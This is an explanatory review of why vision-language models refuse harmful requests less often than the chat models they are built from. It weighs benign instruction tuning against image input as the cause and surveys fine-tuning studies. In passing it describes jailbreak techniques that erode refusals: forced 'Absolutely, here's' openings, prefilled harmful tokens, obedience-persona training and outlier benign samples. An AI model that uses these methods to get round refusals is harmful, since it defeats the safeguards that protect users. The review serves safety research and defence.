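# Benign visual instruction tuning as a confound in measured safety loss of vision-language models

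## Two changes made when a language model is given vision

A vision-language model (VLM) combines a language model with an image encoder, so people can ask it about photographs, charts and screenshots. Most developers start with a chat model that already refuses harmful requests, attach an encoder, and train the combination on a large set of harmless questions and answers about images. The resulting VLM tends to refuse less than the original chat model. In *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*, Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024) gave several VLMs and their underlying language models the same text-only prompts, and the VLMs answered more of the harmful requests.

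Images may well slip past defences the model learned from text, but that result suggests they may not be the only cause of the problem. Training on harmless data also changes the language model's weights, and fine-tuning a chat model on harmless text can weaken its refusals even without images. Developers who add vision normally introduce images and change the weights at the same time, so a before-and-after comparison measures the combined effect. This makes the tuning a confound, a factor that varies together with the one under study. If images cause most of the safety loss, developers can add safety training on images or screen them. If the tuning causes most of it, they can change the tuning data or leave the language model's weights unchanged.

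### Encoder, adapter and backbone

An adapter-based VLM has three parts. The image encoder cuts a picture into patches and turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers that describes it. The language model, called the backbone, predicts text. Between them sits the adapter, which converts the encoder's vectors into a form the backbone can use. Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, write the whole system in three steps:

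V = E(x)

Z = P(V)

p(a | x, q) = f(a | [Z; emb(q)])

Here x is the image, E is the encoder, P is the adapter, emb(q) is the token vectors of the question q, and f is the backbone, which gives the probability of an answer a. The square brackets concatenate the image vectors and the question's vectors into a single sequence. The backbone processes the image vectors the same way it processes word vectors.

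Liu, Li and colleagues built LLaVA, the model family used in many of the safety experiments, from the CLIP image encoder, the Vicuna chat model and a single-matrix adapter (*Visual Instruction Tuning*, 2023). LLaVA-1.5 replaced the matrix with a small two-layer network (Liu, Li and colleagues, *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, 2023). Newer models keep this design. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL also has an encoder, a two-layer adapter and a language model, though its adapter compresses each block of four patches into one token (*Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025).

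Adapters of this kind are called projectors. The main alternative is to add cross-attention layers to the backbone that let text tokens attend to image features. The video model in *MOSS-Video-Preview* (2026) works this way.

### The two training stages

LLaVA's developers trained it in two stages. In the first, they froze the encoder and the backbone and trained only the adapter matrix, using 595,000 pairs of images and captions. Each example asked for a brief description of an image and gave the caption as the correct answer. Liu and colleagues compare this to "training a compatible visual tokenizer for the frozen LLM". The adapter learns to produce vectors that this particular backbone can use.

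The second stage, visual instruction tuning, kept the encoder frozen but updated the adapter and all the backbone's weights on 158,000 examples of conversation, detailed description and reasoning about images. A text-only version of GPT-4 had written the questions and answers from captions and the coordinates of objects in each image. Three passes through the data, at 32 examples per step, gave the backbone roughly 14,800 updates. Only the answer tokens counted towards the training loss, so the backbone was trained to answer, and the data was not designed to train it to refuse.

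LLaVA-1.5 follows the same order, with 558,000 caption pairs and then 665,000 tuning examples. The second set adds academic question-answering data and ShareGPT, a collection of text-only chatbot conversations, so the visual tuning includes some text-only training. Although the recipe is old for the field, *Where to Connect?* (2026) calls it a widely adopted open-source baseline. The paper uses it because a fixed backbone, dataset and recipe let researchers trace a difference to the one component that changed, which makes it useful for safety research too.

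Commercial-scale training is more complicated. *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (Shapourian, Hejazi and colleagues, 2026) still describes the standard recipe as aligning the adapter, usually with the encoder and language model frozen, and then instruction-tuning all parameters. Qwen3-VL, however, was trained on 67 billion tokens in the adapter-only stage alone. All its parameters were then trained on roughly two trillion more tokens of mixed image and text data, followed by supervised fine-tuning, distillation from stronger models and reinforcement learning. Comparing Qwen3-VL with the text-only Qwen3 would therefore capture the effects of far more than visual instruction tuning, and some of the later training could strengthen refusals as easily as weaken them.

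### Where the refusals come from

Refusal training teaches a language model to comply with acceptable requests and decline harmful ones. Meta's report *Llama 2* (2023) describes this training in unusual detail. Annotators first wrote prompts meant to provoke unsafe answers, together with safe replies, and the developers fine-tuned the model on them. After only a few thousand such examples, they switched to reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compared several answers to a risky prompt, a second model learned to predict their preferences, and the developers trained the chat model to give answers that this second model scored highly. Finally, they generated safer answers by putting an instruction such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" before the prompt, then trained the model to give those answers without the instruction. Before the reinforcement learning, an early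 version complied with a request for a scam email asking for 10,000 dollars, but afterwards the model declined.

This safety training used only text, and relatively little of it. The Llama 2 developers had about 100,000 safety examples, compared with 900,000 for helpfulness. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites earlier work in which making refusals about 5% of the fine-tuning examples was often enough to produce safe responses to about 95% of toxic prompts. If so few examples can teach a model to refuse, long training without any refusals could plausibly weaken that behaviour. It is equally plausible that the behaviour never extended to image vectors.

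More safety data also made Llama 2 refuse more harmless prompts, which is known as over-refusal. This was rare on ordinary requests, at about 0.05%, but much more common on a set of 210 prompts that only looked dangerous, such as one asking for a recipe for "Christmas Crack". A model that becomes more willing to answer everything will therefore score better on tests of over-refusal but worse on tests of whether it refuses harmful requests.

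Refusal training also varies. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, trained three language models to refuse by three different methods and found that the method changed how the model computes a refusal internally. An estimate of how much tuning damages one backbone may therefore not apply to another that learned to refuse differently. Some developers have also stopped training models simply to comply or refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes a method OpenAI used for GPT-5 that rewards the model for being as helpful as it can within a safety policy, which often means giving a partial answer. Counting refusal phrases would misjudge many safe replies from such a backbone.

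### Four measurements instead of two

Let H(weights, input) be the harmful-response rate, the percentage of harmful requests that a model answers instead of refusing. The weights are those of either the original backbone or the tuned one, and the input is either text alone or text plus an image. The test requests, chat template and judging method stay the same throughout. The following figures are invented to show the arithmetic.

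| Backbone weights | Text | Text plus image |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | 20 |
| Tuned | 25 | 60 |

Someone who compares the finished VLM, tested with images, with the chat model it came from, tested on text, sees a rise from 5 to 60. That is a loss of 55 points, and it runs diagonally across the table, so the weights and the input both differ. The other two cells allow a split:

Weight effect (on text) = H(tuned, text) − H(original, text) = 25 − 5 = 20

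Image effect (on original weights) = H(original, image) − H(original, text) = 20 − 5 = 15

These add up to 35, which leaves 20 points unexplained. The remainder is the interaction, the part of the loss that appears only when tuned weights and image input occur together:

Interaction = H(tuned, image) − H(tuned, text) − H(original, image) + H(original, text) = 60 − 25 − 20 + 5 = 20

How the 55 points divide between the two causes depends on which we count first. If we count the weights first, tuning raises the rate from 5 to 25 and the image then raises it from 25 to 60, so the weights account for 20 points and the image for 35. If we count the image first, it raises the rate from 5 to 20 and tuning then raises it from 20 to 60, so the image accounts for 15 points and the weights for 40. The image accounts for well over half of the increase in the first order but only about a quarter in the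 second. Economists know this problem well, and *Decomposition scheme matters more than you may think* (2021) gives the general formulas for two factors and shows that the two orders agree only when the interaction is zero.

The standard way to remove the dependence on order is to average over all possible orders. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026), a paper about financial forecasting, explains this method, known as the Shapley value. In the example, it attributes 30 points to the weights and 25 to the image. It does this by splitting the interaction equally between them, and no experiment supports that particular split. Reporting all four cells and choosing the difference that fits the decision is usually more informative. A developer whose product must accept images, and who wants to know how much of the rise a frozen backbone would have prevented, needs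 60 − 20 = 40. A developer deciding whether to switch off image uploads in an already tuned model needs 60 − 25 = 35. Someone who uses the tuned model only for text faces the 20-point rise from 5 to 25.

The size of an interaction also depends on whether it is measured in percentage points or odds. In the example, tuning multiplies the odds of a harmful answer by about 6.3 on text (from 5:95 to 25:75) and by 6 with an image (from 20:80 to 60:40), so there is hardly any interaction in terms of odds. When rates approach 100%, the ceiling can distort the interaction in percentage points in the other direction. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the original model scores 5 on text, either change alone raises the rate to 80, and both together raise it to 95. The interaction is then −60, and whichever change comes first is credited with 75 of the 90 points. A study of a VLM that answers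 nearly every harmful request could therefore attribute most of the damage to either change, depending only on which one it counted first.

In some architectures, the two changes interact by design. ZAYA1-VL-8B, described by Shapourian and colleagues, includes LoRA additions (small low-rank changes to the weights) that are active only for image tokens. A text-only test therefore cannot detect any effect these additions have on refusals.

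### The original weights with an image

Three of the four cells are easy to fill. The fourth, H(original, image), cannot be measured until someone trains an adapter for the original backbone, because a text-only model cannot use raw encoder vectors. In *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) tested the original Llama-2-Chat and a VLM made from it, and their results table has dashes where the original model's scores on image benchmarks would go. Without that cell, a researcher can calculate the effect of changing the weights first and adding images second, but cannot check what the opposite order would give.

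The usual recipe produces a suitable adapter as a by-product. At the end of stage one, the backbone is still unchanged and the model can already interpret images to some extent. In their LLaVA-1.5 paper, Liu and colleagues show the model at this point. Asked about the colour of a man's shirt, it replies that the man is wearing a yellow shirt, and when the prompt asks for a single word, it replies "Yellow". Some developers skip this stage. *Do VLMs Need Vision Transformers?* (2026) trains a new adapter and the language model together from the start, so no adapter for the frozen backbone ever exists. Native multimodal pre-training, which *More Than Seeing* (2026) studies, trains one model on images and text from scratch. Such a model has no original text-only backbone, so the question of what tuning did to the backbone does not apply in this form.

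Where the stage-one adapter exists, it differs from the finished VLM's adapter because stage two trains the adapter along with the backbone. The step from H(original, image) to H(tuned, image) therefore changes both, and the 40 points in the example would include any effect of the new adapter. Using the finished adapter with the original backbone would hold the adapter constant, but stage two fitted that adapter to different weights, and adapters don't transfer easily between backbones. When Lee, O'Neill and colleagues tried to carry an adapter from one family of language models to another with a simple linear mapping of the word vectors, the mapping left 77 to 89% of the variation unexplained, and the adapter needed further training. A tuned backbone is presumably much closer to its original than one model family is to another, so the swap might work tolerably, but it would need checking.

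Training an adapter can also change how a frozen backbone behaves, because the adapter writes directly into the backbone's input and can learn to steer it. Lee, O'Neill and colleagues trained only the adapter, on examples that left the reasoning space empty and went straight to the answer, and the frozen language model largely stopped reasoning before it answered. Reinforcement learning, again on the adapter alone, restored the reasoning. An adapter trained on hundreds of thousands of direct answers might similarly push a frozen backbone towards answering harmful requests. This is a conjecture, since the experiment did not measure refusals, but it is a reason to train the frozen-backbone adapter on the same instruction data as the tuned model and not only on captions. Otherwise the two rows of the table differ in what the adapter has learned as well as in the backbone's weights.

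A VLM that fails to understand a harmful image will produce few harmful answers, so it will look safe. Lee, O'Neill and colleagues guard against the equivalent mistake in capability tests by running every question with and without the image. Their largest adapted model scored 56.8% on MMMU-Pro, a set of university-level questions with images, and 42.3% without the images, so seeing them added 14.5 points. On tasks with several images, 44.5% of its responses contained no usable answer, compared with 1.7% without the images. A safety test of that model on several images could easily count such failures as refusals. Any H(original, image) should therefore be reported with a comprehension score.

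### What counts as the same request

The formulas assume that adding an image leaves the request unchanged, which is sometimes true. In VLSafe, a test set of 1,110 harmful questions paired with harmless pictures, each question makes complete sense without its picture, so a researcher can remove the picture without changing the request. *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models* (2024) uses such material to compare five versions of the input: the original image, a blank image, a noisy image, a caption in place of the image, and the question alone. The blank image helps separate the effect of having image tokens in the input from the effect of what the picture shows.

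Other tests put the harm inside the image. FigStep turns a harmful instruction into a picture of the written words. A photograph of a banknote with the question "How do I make this?" is even harder to match with a text-only version, because the question isn't harmful without the photograph, and a caption makes it harmful only by choosing which details to mention. Even when the image contains only written words, it is not equivalent to the same words given as text. *Text2VLM* (2025) moved parts of text prompts into images and found that models refused harmful requests less often, but also that open-source VLMs frequently failed to understand the task, with an 8-billion-parameter model doing worst. The measured effect of moving a request into an image therefore includes the difficulty of reading it, which lowers the rate of harmful answers, while weaker refusals raise it. This effect should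 be reported in a separate column from the effect of adding a picture to a complete written request.

### Tuning the same backbone on text

Even if all these problems were solved and the weight effect on text really were 20 points, the images in the training data might not be the cause. Any 14,800 updates on harmless questions and answers might have had the same effect. Testing this requires tuning another copy of the original backbone for the same number of steps on a text version of the same data. If this text-tuned backbone scored 22 on the text requests (another invented figure), 17 of the 20 points would come from fine-tuning in general and only 3 from the presence of images during tuning.

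Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2026), in *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, ran this control on audio models rather than vision models. They tuned each model on harmless recordings, and separately on transcripts of the same recordings, with the same LoRA settings and number of training steps. The two versions should lose about as much safety if the cause is tuning in general, and different amounts if it is something specific to audio.

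Replacing the input with text works better for speech than for images, because a transcript preserves almost all the words of a spoken question, while a caption leaves out much of a photograph. Less is lost with the original LLaVA data, because GPT-4 wrote those answers from captions and object coordinates. When that text replaces the image, the answer still follows from the input, and the answer tokens, the only ones that count towards the training loss, are identical. The match is poorer for LLaVA-1.5, whose added datasets include questions about small regions of a picture and lettering in it, which a caption may not mention. Even with the same number of training steps on the same answers, the two runs may change the weights by different amounts. If an answer is easier to predict from a caption than from image vectors that the backbone is still learning to use, the text run will produce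 smaller updates, and part of the gap between the two models will reflect the difficulty of the training rather than the kind of input.

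## Harmless text fine-tuning of Llama-2-Chat and GPT-3.5

Researchers have known since 2023 that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a chat model's refusals. Most of *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), by Qi, Zeng and colleagues, concerns people who deliberately weaken those refusals by training a model on harmful examples. Its last experiments used data that a well-meaning developer might choose, and Roh and colleagues credit them as the first demonstration of the effect.

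Qi and colleagues tuned all the weights of Llama-2-7B-Chat, the smallest of Meta's Llama 2 chat models. They also tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which let them choose only the number of epochs, or passes through the data. The datasets were Alpaca, about 52,000 instructions with answers from an older OpenAI model, and Dolly, about 15,000 examples written by employees of the software company Databricks. They first removed examples containing safety-related phrases, 1,902 from Alpaca and 387 from Dolly, to imitate a developer who takes no precautions. The remaining data therefore contained few if any refusals, and the unfiltered datasets might have done less damage.

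The test set contained 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 categories based on OpenAI's and Meta's usage policies. GPT-4 read the policy, the instruction and the model's answer, then scored the answer from 1 (a refusal) to 5 (full compliance). The harmful-response rate counts only the fives. Each comparison used the same system prompt before and after tuning. These are the rates in percent after one epoch:

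| Tuning data | Llama-2-7B-Chat, before | After | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 0.3 | 16.1 | 5.5 | 31.8 |
| Dolly | 0.6 | 12.1 | 4.5 | 23.9 |
| LLaVA-Instruct | 0 | 18.8 | – | – |

In the Alpaca and Dolly rows, both the training and the test used only text. The rises of 15.8 and 11.5 points for Llama are therefore weight effects in the strict sense, although text data caused them. The tuned Llama models still refused most requests. Both Llama and GPT-3.5 complied more often with requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than with other requests, whichever dataset they were tuned on.

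### The LLaVA-Instruct run

The last row would be a direct estimate of the weight effect of visual instruction tuning if the researchers had tested the tuned model on text alone, but they did not. They connected Llama-2-7B-Chat to a CLIP image encoder and tuned it on 80,000 pairs of images and instructions, half of them conversations and half reasoning questions. In the safety test, they gave the model each harmful instruction as text together with an image of uniform random noise. The original Llama-2-Chat had no adapter, so its 0% presumably comes from text alone. In the notation used earlier, the result is

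H(tuned, noise image) − H(original, text) = 18.8 points

This is another diagonal comparison, so it mixes the weight effect with the effect of a meaningless image. Because the image is noise, the model's compliance can't be due to what the image depicts. But the noise still adds image vectors to the input, which could raise the rate by disrupting refusal or lower it by confusing the model.

The comparison with Alpaca is more informative, because the backbone, learning rate and batch size were the same. The LLaVA-Instruct model answered nine more of the 330 harmful prompts than the Alpaca model (2.7 percentage points), which could easily be chance. It was also trained for longer, with about 625 updates against 390 for Alpaca and 115 for Dolly. The difference therefore gives little reason to think that images in the training data did extra harm. But the visual tuning was light compared with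 the original LLaVA recipe, which has about 24 times as many updates.

### Learning rate, batch size and epochs

The learning rate sets how far each update moves the weights, and the batch size is the number of examples behind each update. Qi and colleagues varied both for Llama-2-7B-Chat on Alpaca, again for one epoch, with these harmful-response rates:

| Learning rate | Batch of 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
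|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 | 23.6 | 20.6 | 15.8 | 16.1 |
| 0.00005 | 46.4 | 37.9 | 31.5 | 34.2 |

Fine-tuning on the same harmless data produced harmfulness rates from 16% to 46%. Raising the learning rate roughly doubled the harmfulness rate at every batch size. The effect of batch size is harder to interpret, because a batch size of 16 also gives eight times as many updates per epoch as a batch size of 128.

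Adding updates by training for more epochs did not do more damage. Llama's harmfulness rate was 16.1% after one epoch, 16.7% after three and 13.0% after five, while GPT-3.5's fell from 31.8% to 27.3% and then 23.0%. Qi and colleagues suspect that overfitting made the models worse at answering requests, including harmful ones. If so, the later decline does not mean that refusals recovered. Other researchers have found that harmfulness rises with more epochs, and *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) points out that most such experiments are run only once, with one set of parameters.

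Restricting which parameters could change did not prevent the safety loss either. Alpaca tuning with LoRA raised Llama's harmfulness rate to 25.2%, more than full tuning did, though the LoRA run used a batch size of 16 and a higher learning rate. Prefix tuning, which freezes all the original weights and learns extra vectors that the model attends to alongside the prompt, raised it to 24.8%. This lends some support to the conjecture that training an adapter could weaken a frozen backbone's refusals. However, the learned prefix was present for every test prompt, while a projector's vectors are present only when someone supplies an image.

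### Why harmless training weakens refusals

Qi and colleagues offer two explanations. One is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses an old skill while learning a new one because the new data contains no examples of the old skill. The other is a tension between being helpful and being harmless. Fine-tuning only on helpful answers may push the model towards complying with every request.

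Refusals seem easy to disturb. In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) added random noise to a chat model's weights without training it on any data. As the noise increased, the model stopped refusing harmful requests, while its general performance declined only slowly. Any sufficiently large change to the weights might therefore reduce safety somewhat, whatever the training data contains.

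Fine-tuning may not fully erase what a model learned in safety training, however. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, tuned a safety-trained model on 100 Alpaca examples and examined which words each layer favoured as the model began its answer to a harmful request. Support for refusal words still grew through the middle and late layers, but support for compliant words grew earlier and ended higher. Starting the answer with a fixed refusal phrase cut the harmful-response rate by 50% with no further training. This suggests that the model still recognised the harmful requests but responded to them differently after tuning. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* similarly argues, from the geometry of the training loss, that tuning shifts safety behaviour to less influential parts of the parameter space without erasing it.

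The best evidence for a general shift towards compliance is an extreme case in which Qi and colleagues wrote ten examples, none with harmful content, to train a model to present itself as completely obedient. After five epochs, Llama's harmful-response rate rose from 0 to 72.1%. Ordinary datasets also reward answering every time, though they contain no declarations of obedience. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) finds that the weight changes that improve a task tend to oppose those that preserve safety. That conflict can't be the whole cause, because Guo and colleagues got similar damage whether they selected examples for high conflict, for low conflict or not at all.

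A third explanation is that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer, as Qi, Panda and colleagues argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024). Llama-2-7B-Chat began its reply to 96.1% of 330 harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When the researchers made the base version of Llama 2, which has had no safety training, start its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot", its harmful-response rate dropped from 68.6% to 2.1%. When they supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the safety-trained model continued harmfully in 42.1% of cases.

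If refusals depend on the opening words, harmless tuning could remove them simply by making other openings more likely. Qi, Panda and colleagues tested this by limiting how far tuning could change the first five tokens. Their method multiplies the ordinary training signal at token position t by a weight

w(t) = 2σ(−β(t) · log r(t))

where r(t) is the probability the tuned model gives the correct token divided by the probability the original model gave it, and σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The weight starts at 1 and shrinks as the tuned model departs from the original, and a larger β makes it shrink faster. The researchers set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. Once a token has become ten times as likely as before, the training signal falls to about 2% of its normal strength at the second token but stays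 at 89% late in the answer.

On Llama-2-7B-Chat, ordinary tuning to summarise dialogues raised the harmful-response rate from 1.5% to 23.4%, while constrained tuning raised it to only 3.2%. For writing database queries, the rate was 15.4% after ordinary tuning and 3.2% after constrained tuning. The constrained models learned both tasks almost as well. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because intervening on the supposed cause removed most of the damage. It doesn't explain why the opening tokens shift, so it is compatible with both forgetting and a drift towards compliance.

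It also doesn't cover every model or task. Tuning on school mathematics raised Llama's rate to only 3.3%, and Google's Gemma-1.1-7B-IT stayed below 3% after all three tasks, even without the constraint. The weight effect of harmless tuning can therefore be close to zero.

### Whether better settings avoid the loss

Kim and colleagues agree that tuning on harmless text often weakens refusals, but they attribute much of the loss to poor training settings. They tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on Dolly and Alpaca, then searched for better values of the learning rate, batch size, number of epochs and gradient accumulation, which combines several small batches into one update. On AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful instructions, the better settings lowered the harmful-response rate from 15.96% to 4.62% for Dolly and from 18.46% to 8.08% for Alpaca. Keeping a running average of the weights during training,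 which holds the model closer to its starting point, lowered the rates further, to 2.70% for Dolly and 3.08% for Alpaca.

These results are a good reason to distrust any single estimate of the damage, but they weaken the 2023 findings less than they seem to. Kim and colleagues describe their default settings as those of Qi and colleagues, yet they used batches of 8 on each of two processors, compared with 128 in the main 2023 runs. The two figures of about 16% also come from different prompts and scoring methods. Kim and colleagues counted any answer without a listed refusal phrase as harmful. When Qi and colleagues tested their Alpaca-tuned Llama on AdvBench with the same kind of keyword scoring, it complied with 5.2% of requests, which is lower than the 8.08% Kim and colleagues reached after optimising. Kim and colleagues' objection therefore applies mainly to training with small batches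 or high learning rates, and it does not overturn the 16.1% measured on the policy-based test.

Some safety loss also seems to remain after careful tuning. With the best settings for Dolly, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B still answered 13.27% of AdvBench requests, down from 63.46%, and Microsoft's Phi-3 answered 18.27%, down from 49.04%. On WildJailbreak, whose prompts disguise harmful requests, the rates after optimisation were 48.85% for Llama and about 66% for the other two. Kim and colleagues don't report scores for the untuned models, so it is unclear how much of the remaining harmful compliance was caused by tuning. All three optimised models also did worse on harmless prompts from WildJailbreak, so part of the apparent safety gain may be over-refusal.

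Gentler settings can reduce accuracy on the target task. *DataRx* (2026) finds that higher learning rates generally improve it. The paper also suggests that earlier studies may have underestimated the safety risk, because they used conservative learning rates and models with unusually strong safety training. The trade-off could be sharper for a VLM, whose backbone has to learn to use a new kind of input. If the settings preserve refusals by barely changing the backbone, the model may understand images poorly.

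LoRA may not prevent safety loss in visual instruction tuning. Kim and colleagues found that it reduced the rate of harmful responses on AdvBench after Dolly tuning from 15.96% to 3.72%. The 2023 result on Alpaca was the opposite, but it came from a less cautious LoRA setup. Guo and colleagues found that LoRA's protection weakened as the tuning data grew, and visual instruction tuning uses hundreds of thousands of examples.

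Tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on general instruction data at the recommended settings raises the harmful-response rate by about 5 to 16 points, depending on the test. A visual weight effect of that size could be explained without involving images. A larger one might come only from a higher learning rate or a smaller batch, so the text-tuned control has to match the VLM's training settings as well as its data. The range for Llama also may not apply to Vicuna, LLaVA's original backbone.

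### Which harmless examples do most damage

The choice of data can matter as much as the settings. Kim and colleagues also tuned Llama on samples of Orca, a Microsoft collection of instructions with detailed explanations. The model complied with 0% of AdvBench requests after tuning on 15,000 examples and 0.19% after tuning on 50,000. They checked whether Orca resembled a safety dataset, but the similarity was far too low to explain the result.

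Damage can also vary widely within one dataset, depending on which examples are used. In *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025), Guan, Hu and colleagues scored Llama-2-7B-Chat's answers for harm on the same five-point scale. The average score was 1.18 before tuning, 1.13 after tuning on 100 random Alpaca examples and 1.38 after tuning on the full dataset. Tuning on 100 unusual but harmless examples raised it to about 3.5, roughly the same as tuning on openly harmful ones.

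Fine-tuning on very short answers damaged safety disproportionately, though it also made the model less useful and its harmful replies brief. This fits the idea that safety training acts mainly on the opening tokens, because a very short answer has few tokens after those. It also raises concern about LLaVA-1.5, whose academic question-answering data contains many answers of one or two words.

Guo and colleagues, by contrast, found that fine-tuning on 100 random harmless examples could be enough to raise harmful-response rates, which reached 85.7% in the worst case. The results probably differ because Guan and colleagues used Meta's chat model, which had been through extensive reinforcement learning, while Guo and colleagues tested models with simpler safety training. A model with weaker safety training may stop refusing harmful requests after fine-tuning on almost any data, in which case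 careful data selection would protect it less.

Two papers from October 2026 examine which training examples reduce safety. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) traces the loss to examples that push the weights in the same direction as unsafe answers do. In Tulu 3, an open instruction-tuning collection, the possible causes include failed tool calls and direct responses. In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) show that training a model to answer harmless requests it originally tended to refuse can make it refuse less in general, including when a request is harmful. This happened only when the required change in behaviour was large and the model could not tie it to a superficial feature of the training prompts. Ordinary harmless data reduced safety comparatively little in their experiments.

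Visual instruction tuning might involve a similar change. A text-only chat model often replies that it cannot see images when someone asks about a photograph, and tuning trains it on hundreds of thousands of examples of answering such questions. But the image vectors are also an easy cue for when the new behaviour applies. If the model learns to stop declining only when an image is present, its refusals could weaken on images but remain largely intact on text, and the safety loss would appear as an interaction instead of a weight effect on text. Wang and colleagues worked only with text, so this is a guess, but it predicts that a tuned VLM will lose much less safety on text-only prompts than on prompts with images.

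## LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-v2 tested on text alone

To measure how much safety VLMs lose on text, Zong and colleagues gave the same written requests, without images, to three VLMs and to the chat models they were built from. Two of the VLMs were LLaVA-1.5 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, built on Vicuna-v1.5. The third was MiniGPT-v2, which Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2023) built on Llama-2-7B-Chat.

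With no image in the prompt, the encoder and projector add nothing to the input, so the backbone alone produces the answer. The original and tuned backbones have the same architecture and receive the same request, and the models always produced the most probable next token, which removes the randomness of sampling. A difference between their answers therefore comes from the weights, so the comparison measures the weight effect on text.

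This control may not hold the system prompt constant. Zong and colleagues used a model's default system prompt if it had one and a generic prompt otherwise, so the two models in a pair could have received different prompts. This matters most for Llama-2-Chat, which Meta originally released with a default prompt that called for safe answers.

The harmful requests came from AdvBench and XSTest. XSTest contains 200 harmful prompts and 250 harmless ones that look alarming, such as a question about how to "shoot" a photo. Zong and colleagues also ran AdvBench with an added instruction to begin the answer with "Absolutely, here's". They counted every answer without a listed refusal phrase as compliance. The table gives the percentage of prompts answered by each backbone and then by the VLM made from it:

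| Backbone and VLM | AdvBench | AdvBench, forced opening | XSTest harmful | XSTest harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B → LLaVA-1.5-7B | 3.28 → 6.45 | 69.42 → 78.27 | 9.5 → 26.5 | 74.0 → 91.2 |
| Vicuna-13B → LLaVA-1.5-13B | 0.38 → 2.12 | 49.81 → 74.23 | 5.5 → 10.0 | 75.2 → 85.2 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat → MiniGPT-v2 | 0 → 19.04 | 7.50 → 22.50 | 3.0 → 16.5 | 68.4 → 88.8 |

All three VLMs answered more harmful requests than their backbones on every test, but the weight effect ranges from under 2 percentage points to more than 24. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, it is 3 points on AdvBench and 17 on XSTest, and other test prompts give much larger estimates for the same pair. AdvBench requests are blunt, so a model with weakened refusals may still decline most of them. On plain AdvBench, the 13B model answered 11 of 520 requests, while its backbone answered 2.

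MiniGPT-v2 answered 99 AdvBench requests, while its backbone answered none. When Qi and colleagues tuned the same backbone on Alpaca, it answered 5.2% under similar keyword scoring, about a quarter of MiniGPT-v2's rate. Images in the training data may explain the difference, but MiniGPT-v2 was also trained for far more steps. Chen, Zhu and colleagues trained LoRA additions to the backbone in three stages, and the first two alone took 450,000 steps, compared with about 390 for the Alpaca run.

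### More answers to harmless prompts too

The VLMs also answered more of the harmless prompts that sound alarming. LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 43 more of the 250 harmless XSTest prompts than Vicuna did, and 34 more of the 200 harmful ones.

Converted to odds, the XSTest response rates of the LLaVA models rose about equally for harmful and harmless prompts. Tuning multiplied the 7B model's odds of answering by about 3.4 for harmful prompts and 3.6 for harmless ones, and the 13B model's by about 1.9 for both. By this measure, the LLaVA models distinguish harmful from harmless requests about as well as Vicuna does, but answer both more readily. That fits a general drift towards compliance better than a loss of the ability to recognise harm. In MiniGPT-v2, the odds rose by a factor of 6.4 for harmful prompts and 3.7 for harmless ones, which suggests that it became more compliant and also lost some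 ability to tell the two apart. But Llama-2-Chat answered only six of the harmful prompts, so its starting odds are a rough estimate.

Tuning also reduced general knowledge. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 36.5% against Vicuna's 48.6%, and the 13B model scored 44.7% against 54.5%. MiniGPT-v2 lost only 4 points but had the largest rise on plain AdvBench. If the models refused less because of general forgetting, the model with the largest MMLU drop would be more likely to have the largest AdvBench rise, but the backbones differ too much for this comparison to be conclusive.

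### Whether the extra answers were harmful

Counting refusal phrases can misclassify nonsense as compliance, because a meaningless reply may contain no refusal phrase. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) tuned chat models on tasks with one-letter or one-word answers. Some of the models then answered harmful requests with a single letter or word, and an automatic judge also marked many of these meaningless replies as unsafe.

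This could affect LLaVA-1.5, since the answers in almost half of its tuning examples are a word, a phrase or the letter of a multiple-choice option. However, its open-ended writing seems to have remained almost as good as Vicuna's. On AlpacaEval, which compares a model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model, LLaVA-1.5-7B won 61.5% of comparisons and Vicuna won 62.5%. Incoherent replies are therefore unlikely to explain much of the rise.

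Zong and colleagues also scored the answers with Llama-Guard, a Meta model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. The unsafe rate at 7B still rose, from 2.5% to 6.9% on AdvBench and from 1.5% to 11.0% on XSTest. MiniGPT-v2 also remained well above its backbone, at 12.5% against 2.1% on AdvBench. At 13B, the effect almost disappeared on ordinary prompts. The XSTest rate was 1.0% before and after tuning, and unsafe answers on AdvBench rose from one to two. The effect at this size was clear only with the forced opening, where the rate rose from 65.4% to 82.1%.

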